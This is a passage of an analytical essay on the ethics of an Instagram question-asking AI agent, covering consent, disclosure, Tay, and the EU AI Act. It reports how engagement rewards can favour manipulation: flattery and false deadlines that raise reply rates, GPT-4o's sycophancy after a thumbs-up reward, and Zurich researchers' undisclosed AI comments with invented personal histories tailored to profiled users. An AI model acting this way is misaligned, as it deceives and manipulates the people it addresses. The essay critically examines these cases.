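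This agreement is evidence that the agent learned something about how people behave. But a norm is a standard of what people find acceptable, which can differ from what gets them to act. Someone may answer a question out of politeness while wishing the account would go away. Silence is even harder to interpret. The agent counts every unanswered question as the same failure, whether the person found it rude, missed it, didn't know the answer or, since the team contacted users worldwide, couldn't read English.

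The agent also had little chance to learn what people find offensive, because Mechanical Turk workers removed rude questions before they reached Instagram. It could mostly learn which questions people find dull or tiring, and asking a dull question isn't rude.

An earlier Instagram study by the same group helps to test whether the response rate tracks norms. In *AI-Based Request Augmentation to Increase Crowdsourcing Participation*, Park, Krishna and colleagues (2019) had an agent ask "Where is this place?" about every travel photo and "What is this food?" about every food photo, and varied only the sentence it added to the question. Each added sentence was based on one of nine strategies from social psychology. Neural networks wrote the sentences for four strategies that depend on the photo (the two kinds of compliment, interest matching and logical justification), and fixed rules produced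 the other five.

The team waited 24 hours for each reply, and crowd workers judged whether it answered the question. *Visual Intelligence through Human Interaction* (Krishna, Gordon and colleagues, 2021) reports the results both for topics the networks had trained on and for new ones.

| Strategy | What the agent adds | Trained topic | New topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | 15.8% | 13.1% |
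| Expertise compliment | praise for the poster's knowledge | 72.9% | 29.6% |
| Content compliment | praise for something in the photo | 59.1% | 69.0% |
| Logical justification | a relevant reason for asking | 55.2% | 19.7% |
| Interest matching | a shared interest in the topic | 45.3% | 85.4% |
| Answer attempt | a guess to confirm or correct | 41.4% | 42.7% |
| Valence matching | an exclamation to suit the caption's mood | 37.4% | 36.1% |
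| Help request | an appeal for help | 31.5% | 32.8% |
| Time scarcity | a 24-hour deadline | 24.6% | 26.3% |
| Random justification | a reason taken from another post | 17.7% | 32.8% |

On trained topics, the four machine-written strategies averaged 58.1%, compared with 15.8% for the plain question. The team posted only 100 questions per strategy, so each rate has a margin of error of up to ten points. The gap between a plain question and a compliment on expertise is too large to be chance, but the much smaller gain from a deadline might be.

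The response rate doesn't measure respect for norms, since telling strangers that they are experts more than quadrupled it without changing the question. Some of the increase probably reflects manners, because "What is this food?" is an abrupt way to address a stranger and most people would say something friendly first. It is mildly reassuring that the two weakest strategies on trained topics were the arbitrary deadline and the random reason.

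Still, Krishna, Gordon and colleagues included the deadline not to be polite but because people tend to act on an expiring opportunity "even if they neither need nor want the opportunity". Another of the agent's lines, "I would like to visit this place", is untrue when a program writes it. An agent rewarded for getting replies would learn to use whichever of these lines raised its response rate.

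The same researchers warn that automating such techniques, which negotiators and marketers have used for decades, could influence people's emotions and behaviour on a much larger scale. They therefore want agents to keep identifying themselves as bots, and online communities to agree on acceptable uses. Their system also included a component that chose a strategy for each person based on details such as their follower count and the mood of their biography, though they tested it on crowd workers and not on Instagram. They suspect that guessing an answer may get a reply now but make the person less willing to help later, which wouldn't show up in a response rate measured after one day.

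The 2022 agent only asked questions and used no flattery or deadlines, so the 2019 results cast doubt on the measure rather than on that agent's behavior. INFORMS's *Research Finds AI-Powered Bots Increase Social Media Post Engagement*, a summary from an association of operations researchers, describes a similar pattern in later work. Bot comments with relevant social cues drew more responses but didn't raise users' overall activity.

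Even explicit approval can mislead training. In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

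Similarly, the Instagram agent's knowledge reward kept it from collecting easy replies for their own sake, which the interaction-only agent did. But neither the knowledge reward nor the interaction reward measures whether people were glad to be asked. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", and a single reply to a comment is also very short-term feedback. The comparison is limited because OpenAI changed several things at once and its account doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings.

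### What people knew, and when

Stanford's Institutional Review Board, which approves research on human subjects, cleared the Instagram study through an expedited review, a route for research with minimal risk. The approval covered both the Instagram users and the Mechanical Turk workers who checked the questions. The workers learned the full purpose of the study before they started, while the Instagram users learned it afterwards.

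The team approached only people whose posts were public. The workers who vetted a question saw the photo but got no link to the post or the poster's account. The agent then posted the question under the photo after the words "We are a computer science research project", which were also in the agent's biography.

The debriefing came 48 hours later as a private message, whether or not the person had replied. It explained that answers would help an AI agent recognise concepts in images, and promised that the photo and the answer would not be released publicly. Anyone who didn't want the team to use their response could reply or send an email.

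There is a reasonable case for this procedure. The risk was low because the agent asked questions like what a table was made of, and anyone could ignore them. Strangers often comment on public Instagram posts. Asking for permission first would itself have required an unsolicited message.

But a person who tells a research project that their table is oak hasn't agreed to let it train an AI on the answer. The debriefing came after people had answered, and they had to object if they didn't want their answers used. Some probably never saw it, because Instagram puts messages from strangers in a separate folder. About seven in ten questions got no informative answer, and the agent used those failures, including people's silence, to train its interaction reward. The debriefing offered to withdraw only a person's response, so people who hadn't replied had nothing to withdraw.

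Calderwood's *A 2018-19 Magic Grant Profile* describes the group's earlier Instagram bot, ELIA, which had by then asked over 400,000 questions. Krishna's stated goal was to treat people less as a source of data and more as partners who actively teach the system. His own goal set a higher standard, because a partner would know from the start that they were teaching an AI.

Krishna and colleagues report that self-identifying as an AI agent made no statistically significant difference to the response rate. They take this to mean that people weren't replying because an AI was a novelty or because they wanted to help a research project. It also suggests that the team had no practical reason to leave AI out of the opening line.

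The finding is hard to judge because the main text doesn't give the number of people in the comparison, and a small test could easily miss a real difference. The text also doesn't describe what people saw when the agent didn't identify itself as an AI. Krishna and colleagues write elsewhere that the research-project line came before every question, so the test may have compared that line with an explicit mention of AI. If the team instead removed the line for some users, those people got less disclosure than the stated procedure provides.

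Stanford HAI adds that the team tested how an AI should introduce itself to get helpful answers and avoid "troll" responses. That is sensible to study, but the introduction that gets the best answers may not be the one that best informs people.

The team was fairly careful with the data. It kept no usernames from Instagram, moved files through secured folders at Stanford and declined to release users' photos. In the paper's illustrations, it replaced those photos with similar ones under Creative Commons licences. But the team had promised in the debriefing to keep answers private, and it published some of them in the paper, such as "It's a square". Publishing a few anonymous words does negligible harm, but unless those users gave permission, the team broke its promise to them.

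### Krishna's rules and the example of Tay

In his lecture, Krishna sets out design rules for agents like this one. The agents should approach only public posts with common hashtags that invite engagement, and should identify themselves before and after the interaction. People should vet what the agents post. Developers should stop agents that don't get positive reactions or responses, publish the rewards the agents use, and inspect training datasets by hand for bias.

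The rule about stopping agents is meant to protect people's attention, but it has no threshold. The team halted the baseline agent but let the active learner post nearly 275,000 questions, even though almost nine in ten were failing by the end. The experiment needed the active learner for comparison, but the people it bothered had not agreed to take part. The rule also wouldn't stop an agent that got its replies through flattery. Publishing the rewards would be more useful in that case, because outsiders could see that the agent earns points for replies and look for side effects.

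Krishna's team also had to address the precedent of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 in the hope that it would improve by talking to people. *Learning from Tay's Encounter with Social Media*, by Raicu, recounts that some users deliberately mistrained it and Microsoft had to apologise for its offensive tweets. According to Stanford HAI, users could not coordinate an attack on Krishna's agent because it chose whom to question.

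This addresses Tay's particular problem well. The agent's frozen decoder also helped, because it couldn't learn a new insult from a reply and repeat it in a question. But neither safeguard does much about biases that many users share, which can arise without coordination. Krishna told Stanford HAI that this problem needs a lot more research. His slides illustrate it with insta_repeat, an Instagram account that collects near-identical photos by different people. An agent that learns from Instagram will mostly see whatever is popular there.

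### Undisclosed AI on Reddit

A later experiment had much weaker safeguards. In April 2025 the moderators of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it, revealed that researchers at the University of Zurich had spent months posting AI-written comments there. The researchers didn't disclose the use of AI, which broke the forum's rules, and some comments included invented personal histories, such as that of a rape survivor. For some comments, they used a language model to guess the poster's age, gender and politics from their past posts and tailor the argument to them. The researchers said that they had checked every comment by hand and that a university ethics committee had reviewed the project, but they decided not to publish after protests.

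Both teams experimented on strangers without prior consent, and both relied on ethics review and human checks. The Stanford team behaved much better. It identified its account as part of a research project, had the agent ask for harmless facts instead of trying to change opinions, and wrote to each person afterwards. The Zurich experiment also shows that success can be a very misleading measure of whether an agent respects norms. In their draft, the researchers reported that the AI comments changed people's minds several times as often as human comments did, yet every AI comment broke the forum's written rules.

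### What the law now requires

European law now covers this kind of disclosure. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with an AI. The law firm Goodwin explains in *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) that this duty has applied since 2 August 2026, and that the amendment postponing the Act's rules for high-risk systems left it in place. CMS, another law firm, notes an exception for cases where the AI would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed person, and puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

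The 2022 opening line would probably fail this test, because it mentions research but not AI, and a short question under a photo could easily come from a student. The debriefing would be too late, since the Act requires disclosure by the time of the first interaction. A university that repeated the experiment might be exempt, because the Act doesn't apply to systems developed and used solely for scientific research. A company running such an agent as a product would have to comply, but Article 50 only requires it to inform people, so it could still send questions to strangers who had never agreed to receive them.
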